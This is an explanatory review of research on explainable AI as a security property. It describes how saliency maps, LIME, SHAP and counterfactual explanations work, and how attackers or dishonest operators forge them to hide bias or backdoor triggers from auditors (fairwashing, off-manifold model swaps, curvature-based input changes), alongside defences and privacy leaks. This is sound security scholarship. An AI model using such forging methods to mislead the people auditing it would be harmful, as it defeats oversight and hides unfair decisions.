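# Explainability of AI systems as a security property: the literature and its evidence

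## What an explanation of an AI decision is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for AI systems' decisions. A bank that turns down a loan may have to tell the applicant why. A radiologist wants to see which part of a scan led a program to report a tumour, and a security analyst wants to know why a scanner flagged one file as malware and let another through. People use such explanations to check, debug or audit a system, or to contest its decisions. Because people act on explanations, an attacker may want to falsify them. An attacker may also want to extract a trade secret or a patient's record from them. Security research on explainability studies both dangers, and whether explanations can help defenders notice an attack.

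### Models, predictions and explanations

A *model* is a function f that takes an input x, here a list of numbers called features, and returns a *prediction* f(x), which may be a score, a probability or the name of a class. A training procedure usually sets the function's internal parameters by fitting them to past examples. A large neural network has millions of interacting parameters, and even its designers cannot find the reason for a prediction simply by reading them.

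An *explanation* is any output offered as the reason for a prediction, or as a summary of how the model works. An *explainer* is the method or program that produces it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, write the explanation of a prediction as a function of its own:

e(x) = φ(f, x; R)

Here φ is the explainer and R is whatever it uses besides the model f and the input x, such as background records to compare against, training examples, the model's gradients, or a program that generates alternative inputs. An attacker can alter the explanation by changing φ, f, x or R, and reviews of the field sort attacks largely by which of these the attacker changes.

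A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs. Most explainers are *post-hoc*, meaning that they work on an existing model that was not designed to be readable.

A small lender will serve as the example. It knows three things about each applicant, and it has standardised them, so that every feature has mean zero and a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average applicant. Its model is

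score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 0.4 × debt

and it accepts anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant has the values (1, −1, 2): a good income, a short time in work, heavy debt. Her score is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the lender refuses her.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of a model lists, for each feature, how fast the prediction changes when that feature alone changes a little. For the lender's model, the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.4), the three weights. It is the same for every applicant because the model is linear.

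The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, which is easy to confuse with how much each feature contributed to the score. The gradient for years employed is positive because more years would raise the score, but this applicant's few years of employment lowered hers. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the feature's value, which here gives (0.5, −0.3, −0.8).

For an image, the features are pixels, and a heat map of their scores is called a *saliency map*. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes the early method for deep networks, which takes the absolute value of each gradient, keeps the largest value among a pixel's colour channels, and usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Because absolute values are never negative, debt in the lender example would score 0.4, and a reader couldn't tell that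 it counts against the applicant.

In deep networks the raw gradients are also noisy and scattered, so later methods smooth them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from about fifty copies of the image, each with random noise added. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network, which represents the image only coarsely, and highlights broad, stable regions of the image. These methods need access to the model's internals, known as white-box access. A black-box explainer can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

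### LIME and SHAP

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is the best-known black-box explainer. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may still be simple near one input. LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or image patches. It then makes many variants by deleting parts at random, and runs the model on each. Finally, it fits a linear model with few terms to the predictions, giving more weight to variants closer to the original input, and reports the linear model's coefficients. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model being explained, L measures the disagreement between g and f in a neighbourhood π around the input, and Ω penalises complexity. The explanation is meant to hold only in that neighbourhood.

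The choices made in the fit matter even when the model is linear. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that a version of LIME with continuous variants returns weights proportional to the model's own, so the lender would get some multiple of (0.5, 0.3, −0.4). For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that LIME returns roughly the model's coefficient for a word times the word's value in the document, up to a constant. This is closer to gradient times input.

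The default version for tables instead cuts each feature into quartiles and records only whether a variant falls into the same quartile as the applicant. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the exact weights that this procedure gives on a linear model. If the lender's features are independent and normally distributed, and the neighbourhood is so wide that all variants count equally, the formula yields about (0.85, −0.51, −0.68), so income now ranks first, ahead of debt. Each number is the model's weight for a feature times the difference between the feature's average inside the applicant's quartile and its average outside.

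They also proved that the wrong neighbourhood width can make an important feature vanish from the explanation. Whoever runs the explainer picks that width. A companion paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), found that LIME produces misleading artefacts on models that split the input space into boxes. These problems arise without an attacker. LIME also draws its variants at random, so the settings don't fully determine its output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that kind of uncertainty as a reason to doubt individual explanations.

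SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Before anything is known about the applicant, her expected score is the average, 0. Learning her income raises it to 0.5, learning her years in work lowers it to 0.2, and learning her debt lowers it to −0.6. These changes are the SHAP values, (0.5, −0.3, −0.8). If the features are independent, the values are the same in any order, and each equals the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models.

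The attraction of SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that assign each feature a number and add them up, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- the numbers add up to the prediction, counted from the base value;
- a missing feature gets zero;
- a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

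The theorem does not specify what "not knowing" a feature means, so the SHAP values depend on R. If the lender took its averages over a group of heavily indebted applicants, with mean debt 2, this applicant's debt would get a SHAP value of 0 even though the model had not changed. Correlation between features also affects the values. If income and years employed are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, learning one shifts the expectation of the other, and averaging over the orders gives (0.7, −0.5, −0.8).

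Calculating exact SHAP values means evaluating every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added, so in practice explainers approximate the values. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to altered inputs, much as LIME does, but weights those inputs differently.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have received it with an income of £45,000. For the small lender, a counterfactual is "if your debt had been 0.5, we would have accepted you", because 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.

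Raising income from 1 to 2.2 also brings the score to 0, as does raising years employed from −1 to 1. Wachter and colleagues choose among such answers by searching for an input that reaches the desired score while staying as close as possible to the original. Which input is closest depends on the distance measure. They suggest dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature normally varies, then adding up the results, which tends to give answers that alter only a few features. If the lender's three features vary equally by that measure, the income change (1.2) is smaller than the debt change (1.5). With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest point alters all three features a little, to 1.6 for income, −0.64 for years employed and 1.52 for debt. The debt-only answer is not the closest by either measure, but the lender might still prefer it, since an applicant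 can often pay down a loan sooner than she can get a raise. Wachter and colleagues allow for such considerations.

They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. When they restricted race to its two valid values, the counterfactuals they published for black students changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depends on race. But an auditor cannot conclude that race was irrelevant from a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only one of the ways to change the decision.

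### Surrogates and readable models

A *global surrogate* is a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first over the whole range of inputs. For example, a surrogate for the lender's model might be "accept if income is at least as high as debt". *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original agree. Here it is about 86 per cent if the features are independent and normally distributed. The rule matches the model's decision on this applicant but omits years employed, so a surrogate can have fairly high fidelity and still leave out a feature the model uses.

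Some models, such as short linear formulas, shallow decision trees and brief lists of rules, are simple enough to read directly. Lundberg and Lee hold that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and this applies to the lender's formula. But models of these kinds become unreadable when they grow too large. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features.

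For the refused applicant, the feature-by-feature outputs look like this:

| Explainer | Income | Years employed | Debt | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | change in score per unit of change in the feature |
| LIME, default for tables, very wide neighbourhood | 0.85 | −0.51 | −0.68 | effect of being in this quartile rather than outside it |
| SHAP | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | contribution relative to the average applicant |
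| Counterfactual | stays at 1 | stays at −1 | falls from 2 to 0.5 | change that would reverse the refusal |

All four rows are correct, but they answer different questions. An honest lender could provide any of them, which lets a dishonest lender choose the one that suits it best.

A language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is a different sort of explanation because the model being explained writes it.

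### How explanations bear on security

Security researchers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack on *integrity* makes a system produce something other than what it should. An attack on *confidentiality* gives somebody information that they have no right to. Three attacks on ordinary predictions recur throughout the literature:

- An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong.
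- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the training data in order to change what the model learns.
- A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input.

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals are both small changes to an input that alter the decision, and Wachter and colleagues note that the same algorithms can find either. They serve different purposes and usually rely on different distance measures. Attackers on images tend to spread imperceptible changes over many pixels, while a person who wants to understand a decision needs a few visible changes.

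Explainability affects security partly because a falsified explanation misleads the applicants, auditors or engineers who rely on it. This is a failure of integrity even if the prediction stays correct. Noppel attributes the weakness to the rule of thumb needed to reduce a deep network's behaviour to a few scores, since an attacker who knows the rule can target it directly. He argues that forgeable explanations may leave a system worse off than having none, because operators may accept whatever looks reasonable. Attacks on software cannot establish this claim about how operators behave.

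A true explanation can reveal the model or private data. In the lender's case, the gradient is the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can work back from the SHAP values to the applicant's figures. Companies have long cited trade secrets, privacy and the risk of gaming as reasons for saying little about their algorithms, and Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactuals to disclose only a minimum. But a counterfactual still marks a point next to the line between acceptance and refusal, which helps anyone trying to copy the model.

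Either sort of explanation can also help or hinder the people defending a system. A backdoor trigger is the part of the input that decides the outcome, so an accurate saliency map tends to highlight it, and defenders have built detectors that rely on this. A forged map can hide the trigger from these detectors. Attackers can also use accurate explanations. For example, a malware author who learns which features got a file flagged knows what to change.

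### Faithful, robust, plausible

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reflects what determined the prediction. *Robustness* is how little the explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. *Plausibility* is how reasonable the explanation looks to a human reader. Someone who has only a single explanation can judge only its plausibility.

Suppose the lender quietly starts subtracting 0.7 from the score of everyone in certain postcodes, including this applicant's, but keeps issuing SHAP values from the old formula. She still receives (0.5, −0.3, −0.8). This explanation is plausible, and it is robust because small changes in her figures change it only slightly, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the postcode penalty. When she pays her debt down to 0.5, the level given by the old counterfactual, the lender refuses her again because her true score is now −0.7.

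An explanation can also be faithful without being robust. A lender might score applicants on debt alone when debt is above 1.9, and on income alone otherwise. If an applicant's debt fell from 2 to 1.8, the explanation of her score would change from debt alone to income alone. Both explanations would be accurate, but an observer who saw the explanation change completely after such a small change in debt might well suspect tampering.

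Ribeiro and colleagues report an explanation that was informative because it looked wrong. They trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing correctly. LIME showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. A reader who judged LIME by whether its explanations looked plausible would have rejected it, although the fault lay in the data and the classifier.

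The opposite mistake, trusting an explanation because it looks convincing, is probably more dangerous when someone is attacking the system. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) singles out randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which showed that judging saliency maps by eye can favour methods people find compelling over methods that track the model. If explanations are judged this way, an attacker only has to make a forged one look convincing.

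## What the literature reviews cover

Several groups have reviewed the research on forged explanations and explanations that leak information. Their reviews are good evidence of what researchers have studied and neglected, but weak evidence that any particular attack works, because they rely on the experiments they cite, and repeated citation doesn't make an experiment's result more certain.

Six reviews matter most here. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) covers ways of evaluating explanations in general. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) covers the use of explanations in cybersecurity. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common at security conferences.) Three reviews cover attacks on explanations: a survey by Baniecki and Biecek, *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning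 in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), and *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues). A review by Oksuz and colleagues covers privacy attacks.

| Review | Question | Source of the papers | Number of papers | Sorted by | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembinsky and colleagues | How can one measure an explanation's quality without human subjects? | systematic search under a published protocol | 362 | quality measured, explanation type, evaluation context | no agreed standard; the metrics form 41 groups |
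| Nadeem and colleagues | Who uses explanations in security work, and for what? | keyword search, papers since 2014 | over 300 read, 75 classified | user, objective, security task, model, explainer | most tools serve analysts, but few authors tested them on people |
| Baniecki and Biecek | How can attackers manipulate explanations and fairness metrics, and what stops them? | major machine-learning venues, then citations | over 50 | what the attacker changes | several attacks have no clear defence |
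| Noppel and Wressnegger | How can attackers manipulate explanations of single predictions, and what would robustness mean? | no search method given | 30 in the table of attacks | what the attacker changes and what stays the same | defences are scarce, and authors use "robustness" in different senses |
| Pachl and colleagues | How does explainability add to the ways of attacking a system? | three earlier surveys, major venues, then citations, to March 2024 | over 70 | target of the attack, data type, explainer | attackers can use explanations more easily than they can falsify them |
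| Oksuz and colleagues | How do explanations help attackers copy models and recover data? | the authors' own collection, checked against other reviews, to August 2026 | 25 | attacker's goal and route to the explanation | no type of explanation is always unsafe |

### General reviews of explainable AI

Security researchers cite general reviews mostly to avoid having to describe the field themselves. Noppel and Wressnegger refer their readers to ten, including *Peeking inside the black-box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) and *A survey of methods for explaining black box models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2019). Pachl and colleagues also cite the first of these, and Baniecki and Biecek also cite the second.

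A table in which Dembinsky and colleagues compare 30 earlier reviews gives a rough idea of how much general reviewers care about attackers. It lists the qualities that the reviewers wanted in an explanation for 16 of the reviews. Nine of these lists include robustness, sometimes called stability or continuity, but none includes privacy or resistance to an attacker. Nauta and colleagues, for example, list twelve qualities, including correctness, compactness and continuity, but no security property. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven, of which continuity is the closest to security. This is a crude measure, since a reviewer can discuss attacks without giving them a heading, and the table has no such list for the other 14 reviews, including a well-known one by Vilone and Longo.

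Continuity is also a weaker requirement than security, because an explanation that barely changes under random noise may still change completely under a single alteration that an attacker has searched for.

However, general reviewers have described a problem that attackers can exploit. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks wrong, people can't tell whether the explainer or the model is faulty. Tampering is a third possible cause, and it makes the explanation look wrong in the same way.

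### Reviews of explanations in cybersecurity

Nadeem and colleagues distinguish three groups of people who use explanations in security work. Model users, such as malware analysts, want to understand the model's verdict. Model designers want to find faults in the model. Adversaries want to evade it. The reviewers sort the literature by four objectives: helping users, checking models, checking the explanations themselves, and attacking.

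Nadeem and colleagues classified 58 per cent of the studies they reviewed as helping users, but only 14 per cent of the studies tested anything on people, with a median of eight participants. Seventeen studies never specified who the explanation was for, and six treated the analyst and the designer as the same person. Nadeem and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because the two groups differ in expertise and often work in different departments or organisations. An explanation that suits one group may be too technical or too vague for the other.

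Their most useful point for security is that analysts and attackers use explanations in much the same way, but with opposite intentions. According to Nadeem and colleagues, some authors offer explanations to users and designers without noticing that adversaries can see them too.

Nadeem and colleagues' figures of 58 and 14 per cent need some care because they describe a chosen sample. Seven researchers searched repositories and conference proceedings, and at least two of them examined each paper independently, but they then picked 75 representative studies from the more than 300 they had read. The sample is also ageing, as the newest studies in their table date from 2022. The review was first posted in August 2022 and last revised in March 2023.

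Two other reviews cover narrower parts of cybersecurity. Pawlicki and colleagues (2024) collected metrics for evaluating explanations in the field; Dembinsky and colleagues counted 86. Charmet and colleagues reviewed attacks on explanations in security applications, and Pachl and colleagues used that review as one of their starting points.

### How reviewers classify attacks

The three reviews of attacks on explanations classify the attacks in largely the same way, by what the attacker changes and by whether the prediction and the explanation look the same as before.

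*Input manipulation* means changing what someone submits to the model. The change usually has to be too small to notice, which Noppel and Wressnegger write as d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the largest change allowed. The attacker may control only part of the input, as with a sticker in a photograph, or may need a single change that works on every input. Of the 30 attack papers in their table, 16 manipulate the input alone.

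*Data manipulation* can involve poisoning the training data, which changes the model and therefore its explanations. An attacker can also tamper with an explainer's background records, which changes the explanation but not the model.

*Model manipulation* means changing the model's parameters or replacing the model. The new model has to pass whatever checks the owner makes before using it. Noppel and Wressnegger formalise two such checks. An accuracy check requires the manipulated model to score at most ε below the original on test data. An agreement check requires the two models to give different answers on at most a share ε of inputs. The agreement check is harder to pass, because two models that each decide 90 per cent of loan applications correctly can still disagree on 20 per cent of them if they make their mistakes on different applications.

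*System manipulation* gives the attacker control of the whole service that returns predictions and explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that such an attacker can easily pass both checks, because the original model can keep making the predictions while something else produces the explanations. The attacker is often the company that runs the service.

The possible results are easiest to see in a grid:

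| | Explanation looks as before | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | no attack | prediction-preserving attack |
| Prediction changes | explanation-preserving attack | dual attack |

Pachl and colleagues give a medical example of a prediction-preserving attack. Someone alters a CT image so that the program reaches the same diagnosis but highlights a different region, and the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. In an explanation-preserving attack, the diagnosis would be wrong but the highlighted region would look normal. In a dual attack, the diagnosis would be wrong and the highlighting would draw the radiologist's attention to a harmless region.

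An attack's cell in the grid can depend on which model "as before" refers to. The lender that secretly penalises certain postcodes but still issues SHAP values from its old formula could go in either of two cells. Compared with a lender that applies the same penalty and admits it, it makes the same decisions but gives false reasons for them, so the attack is prediction-preserving. Compared with the lender's own past, the decisions have changed but the stated reasons haven't, so the attack is explanation-preserving. Noppel and Wressnegger treat the biased model as the original when they classify fairwashing, which makes it prediction-preserving.

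They also sort attacks by how precisely the attacker controls the forged explanation. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the explanation as different as possible from the true one. In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for the same explanation for every input. In a semi-targeted attack, the attacker derives the forgery from the true explanation, for example by inverting it so that the important features look unimportant.

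Defenders need to know which of these attacks they expect, because a defense against one can make another easier. Keeping explanations stable when the input changes slightly hinders an attacker who wants to alter the explanation, but it helps one who wants to alter the prediction while the explanation still looks normal. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that every notion of robustness in their hierarchy helps some attackers in this way. Requiring explanations to change whenever the prediction does would expose the second attacker, but it would help an attacker who wants to change both.

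### Where the reviewers disagree

The reviews disagree most clearly about data poisoning. Baniecki and Biecek list it among the ten most common attacks on explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger, writing a year later, call its relevance to such attacks an "open research question". Both reviews cite the same poisoning study, by Zhang and colleagues. Noppel and Wressnegger describe its method as surrounding chosen inputs with poisoned training samples, and consider this a lot of effort for the few explanations it changes.

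Baniecki and Biecek use "data poisoning" both for tampering with training data and for tampering with an explainer's background data, the records from which it computes its output. For background data they cite four studies of explanations, including attacks on SHAP and on partial dependence plots, which show a feature's average effect on predictions. Most of these studies concern global explanations, which Noppel and Wressnegger leave out. For training data, the entry in Baniecki and Biecek's summary cites three studies, all on attacks against fairness metrics. They list the study by Zhang and colleagues under backdoors in one table and under data poisoning in another. Experimenters have repeatedly shown that tampering with background data works, but both reviews contain much less evidence for poisoning a training set specifically to change explanations.

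The reviews also classify the same work differently. Lakkaraju and Bastani constructed misleading summaries of a model without changing the model. Baniecki and Biecek treat this as a change to the explanation and call it "trust manipulation", Noppel and Wressnegger class it as system manipulation, and Pachl and colleagues discuss it under model manipulation. Counts of attacks by category would therefore differ between the three reviews even if they covered the same papers.

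Pachl and colleagues make two doubtful claims about gaps in the research. They call research on changing the explanation while preserving the prediction "sparse", but their table lists 16 papers that do this to gradient-style explanations of images by altering the input. They may have meant only fairwashing, which they mention in the same sentence. They also appear to report that nobody had used explanations to help poison training data or plant backdoors, but Nadeem and colleagues had already cited a 2021 poisoning attack as an example of this.

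### Reviews of privacy

Other reviews cover explanations that reveal the model or private data. Nguyen and colleagues organise the subject by type of explanation. Allana and colleagues cover 57 studies in a scoping review, which maps a field broadly. Oksuz and colleagues cover only 25 studies, although they searched until 2 August 2026.

Oksuz and colleagues included fewer studies, 25, because their criteria were stricter. Each study had to cover an attack that used an explanation and aimed at model extraction, membership inference or model inversion. It also had to describe the attacker precisely enough to show how the explanation reached them. The review excluded attacks that re-identify people by linking counterfactuals to other records, and leaks from gradients that computers exchange while training a model together. Thirteen of the studies deal with extraction, nine with membership inference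 and four with inversion, with one study counted under both extraction and membership inference.

Oksuz and colleagues mainly object that researchers use "black-box" to describe very different attackers. The usual definition covers both a service that returns only "accept" or "refuse" and one that hides its parameters but returns the gradient with each prediction. For the small lender, that gradient is the entire set of weights. Oksuz and colleagues therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from how the attacker obtains an explanation. They don't rank the attacks, because a surrogate with 93 per cent fidelity and a reconstructed image that closely resembles the original are different kinds of failure with no common scale.

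Pachl and colleagues conclude that explanations computed from a network's gradients are more vulnerable to membership inference than those computed by altering inputs, such as LIME's. They base this on one study, by Shokri and colleagues. Pachl and colleagues report that Shokri's team only conjectured that LIME-type explanations do not leak membership, and thought it entirely possible that they do. Oksuz and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that risk depends on what the explanation reveals, to whom, and what else that person knows, fits this evidence better.

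### Searches, datasets and gaps

Of the six reviews, only the one by Dembinsky and colleagues followed PRISMA, guidelines for reporting where reviewers searched, which terms they used, and why they excluded papers. Other researchers can repeat such a search and see what it missed. Baniecki and Biecek started from a 2019 attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, gathered papers from four machine-learning conferences and two journals, and then followed citations. Oksuz and colleagues state that theirs is not a PRISMA review.

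Following citations is a reasonable way to explore a young field whose authors haven't settled on search terms. But it tends to miss papers that the core authors don't cite, such as work by malware researchers who use other vocabulary. It also makes the reviews less independent of one another. Pachl and colleagues took papers from the surveys by Baniecki and Biecek and by Noppel and Wressnegger, and Oksuz and colleagues checked their collection against four earlier reviews. When several of these reviews report the same gap, they may have carried it over from an earlier review.

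None of the reviews can show how often attacks succeed. Baniecki and Biecek, for example, tabulate papers that introduce an attack, and researchers seldom publish new attacks that failed.

The experiments also draw on a narrow range of data. Baniecki and Biecek find that 8 of 11 studies of attacks on explanations of image classifiers used ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They find more variety in tabular data, but at least seven of the nine defences they list as tested on tables used a credit dataset. A defence that works on public credit data may fail on hospital records with hundreds of correlated measurements, and these studies give little basis for predicting whether it will.

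The reviewers mostly agree on what is missing. In 2023 Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed backdoors, data poisoning, or attacks on explanations of language models or on explanations in terms of human concepts. They also found no study of an attacker who knows which defence protects an explanation and designs the attack around it. This gap casts doubt on existing defences, because testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is an easy test. A year later Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no work on cleaning inputs or models specifically to remove attacks on explanations. They expected methods developed for ordinary attacks to work here in many cases, but left this to be tested. Pachl and colleagues add time series, audio and graphs to the neglected types of data. These findings describe the literature up to 2023 or 2024, and later work may have filled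 some of the gaps.

None of these counts measures how often attacks happen. Nadeem and colleagues found 42 articles on Google Scholar for 2015 that matched "explainability", "learning" and "cybersecurity", and more than 2,600 for 2021. This growth of about sixtyfold in research interest is no reason to think that attacks grew as much. A researcher can attack an explanation on a laptop with public data and publish the result within months, whereas a company that forges explanations has good reason to hide it, and its customers may never find out. Estimating how common such attacks are would require records of deployed systems, including those where someone looked for tampering and found none. As a first step, Baniecki and Biecek proposed a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from explanations in real use, modelled on the AI Incident Database.

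## What has been proved about explanations

Researchers have proved results about how freely someone can alter an explanation and how much a true explanation reveals. A proof can show that a kind of explanation is unsafe in every case that meets the proof's conditions, which a count of published attacks can't do. But the conditions matter as much as the result, because a theorem that assumes exact gradients or unlimited queries may not apply to any service in use.

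### Two models that agree on every record

Suppose a dataset has two columns, x₁ and x₂, that always hold the same number, such as a length in metres and the same length in feet after standardisation. One model computes f = x₁ and another computes f′ = x₂. They make the same prediction on every record, so no test on real data can tell them apart. Yet their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which attribute the prediction entirely to x₁ in the first model and entirely to x₂ in the second.

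Both explanations are accurate. An owner who wants to hide a model's reliance on x₁ can replace f with f′ and publish the true gradient of f′. The mixture (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂ also makes the same predictions for any λ, and its gradient is (1 − λ, λ), so the owner can publish almost any pair of numbers that add up to 1 as the gradient.

SHAP's result depends on how the explainer fills in a feature whose value is withheld. If it fills in the missing column at random from other records, it creates inputs in which the columns differ, and it gives x₁ all the credit for f. If it infers the missing column from the known one, it gives each column half the credit for both models. The owner can't manipulate this second version by swapping f for f′, but it gives credit to a column that the model ignores. To find out which column the model reads, an auditor has to try an input that never occurs in the data,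 such as (1, 0), for which f returns 1 and f′ returns 0.

### Data that leave the gradient free

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same freedom exists whenever the data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Its simplest example is a bank that scores applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decisions. If the multiple is 1,000, the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender looks negligible.

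A careful reader could see through this version by adding the two financial contributions. For an applicant with an income of 1, they are 400.1 from income and −400 from tax, which sum to 0.1, far below the 0.9 for gender. A chart of absolute values would hide the fact that they nearly cancel.

The general theorem concerns data with D features that lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions, called the data manifold. The model's predictions on the data determine how its output changes along the surface, but not perpendicular to it. Anders and colleagues prove that any function on the surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen slopes in the perpendicular directions. So for any model and any target explanation, there is a second model that makes the same predictions on the surface and whose gradient differs from the target only in the d directions along the surface. They scale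 the gradients and the target so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. Each of the d directions then adds at most 1 to the squared error and the others add nothing, so the mean squared error over all D features is at most d/D.

For images of 784 pixels (D) that varied in only 14 independent ways (d), the bound would be about 0.018. This is loose for some targets: a map that marks 5 per cent of the pixels at 0.5 and leaves the rest at zero has a mean square of 0.0125, so even a blank map would be within the bound. The theorem is most informative when d is a tiny fraction of D, or when the target covers much of the image.

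The proof covers the gradient, the gradient times the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through a network. It does not cover LIME or SHAP. The attacker must control the model, as the operator of a service does. Tables often meet the condition on the data exactly, because they contain totals alongside their parts, or a set of yes/no columns where only one is 1 in each row. For photographs the condition is a conjecture, which Anders and colleagues expect to hold widely, but nobody can write down the surface on which photographs lie. The theorem also does not provide a way to find the second model.

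They therefore tested whether ordinary training would produce one, by training copies of image classifiers to match the originals' outputs while producing saliency maps in the shape of the number 42. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The forged maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The same manipulated model produced forged maps under three explainers: the gradient, the gradient times the input, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Because the copies matched the originals only approximately, the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim than the theorem.

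The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to discard the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the data surface. Two models that agree on the data must then receive the same explanation. In the example with two equal columns, both gradients become (0.5, 0.5). For the bank, the honest and the manipulated model both get about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender dominates again. Like the second version of SHAP, the (0.5, 0.5) result cannot show which of the two equivalent columns the model reads.

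In practice the explainer has to estimate the surface from examples. On the two simpler datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat patch to each image's nearest neighbours. Images in CIFAR10 had too few near neighbours for this, so they trained another neural network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and difficult for larger datasets such as ImageNet.

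### Curvature and altered inputs

An attacker who can't change the model may still be able to alter the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for small changes to a picture that would replace its saliency map, as produced for a trained image classifier, with one they chose. They tested six explainers, each on 100 randomly selected pictures from ImageNet. In each run a second picture supplied the target map, so a photograph of a dog, for instance, acquired the explanation of a cat. The search minimised the distance between the picture's map and the target map, plus a penalty for any change in the classifier's output, over a few thousand steps.

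The forged maps closely resembled their targets, and the pictures looked almost unchanged. Every picture kept its classification, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. Results were similar for three other network designs and for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. All inputs that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If an attacker moves the input along the surface, the prediction stays the same, and the gradient changes direction only as far as the surface bends. They prove that

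‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are two inputs on the surface, d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood.

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. If the surface is a circle of radius 10, a step of length 1 can change n by at most 0.1, a turn of about six degrees. With a radius of 0.5 the limit is 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The small lender's model is linear, so its surfaces are flat and no change to an applicant's figures can change its gradient.

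The bound holds only if the gradient stays clear of zero, the piece of surface under study is connected, and the network is smooth. Most of the classifiers that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked were not smooth because they used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The surfaces of such a network have sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

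Their remedy replaces each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, whose parameter β sets how sharp the bend is. This limits the curvature to at most β × C, where C depends on the network's weights. The explainer uses this smoothed copy of the network, while the original still makes the predictions. A β of around 1 worked well, and lowering β on a manipulated picture restored the original saliency map. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took 10 to 50 runs of the network instead of one.

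Smoothing makes the map less faithful, because the map describes a smoother network than the one that made the decision. An operator also can't get a number from the theorem until someone has bounded C for the network in question.

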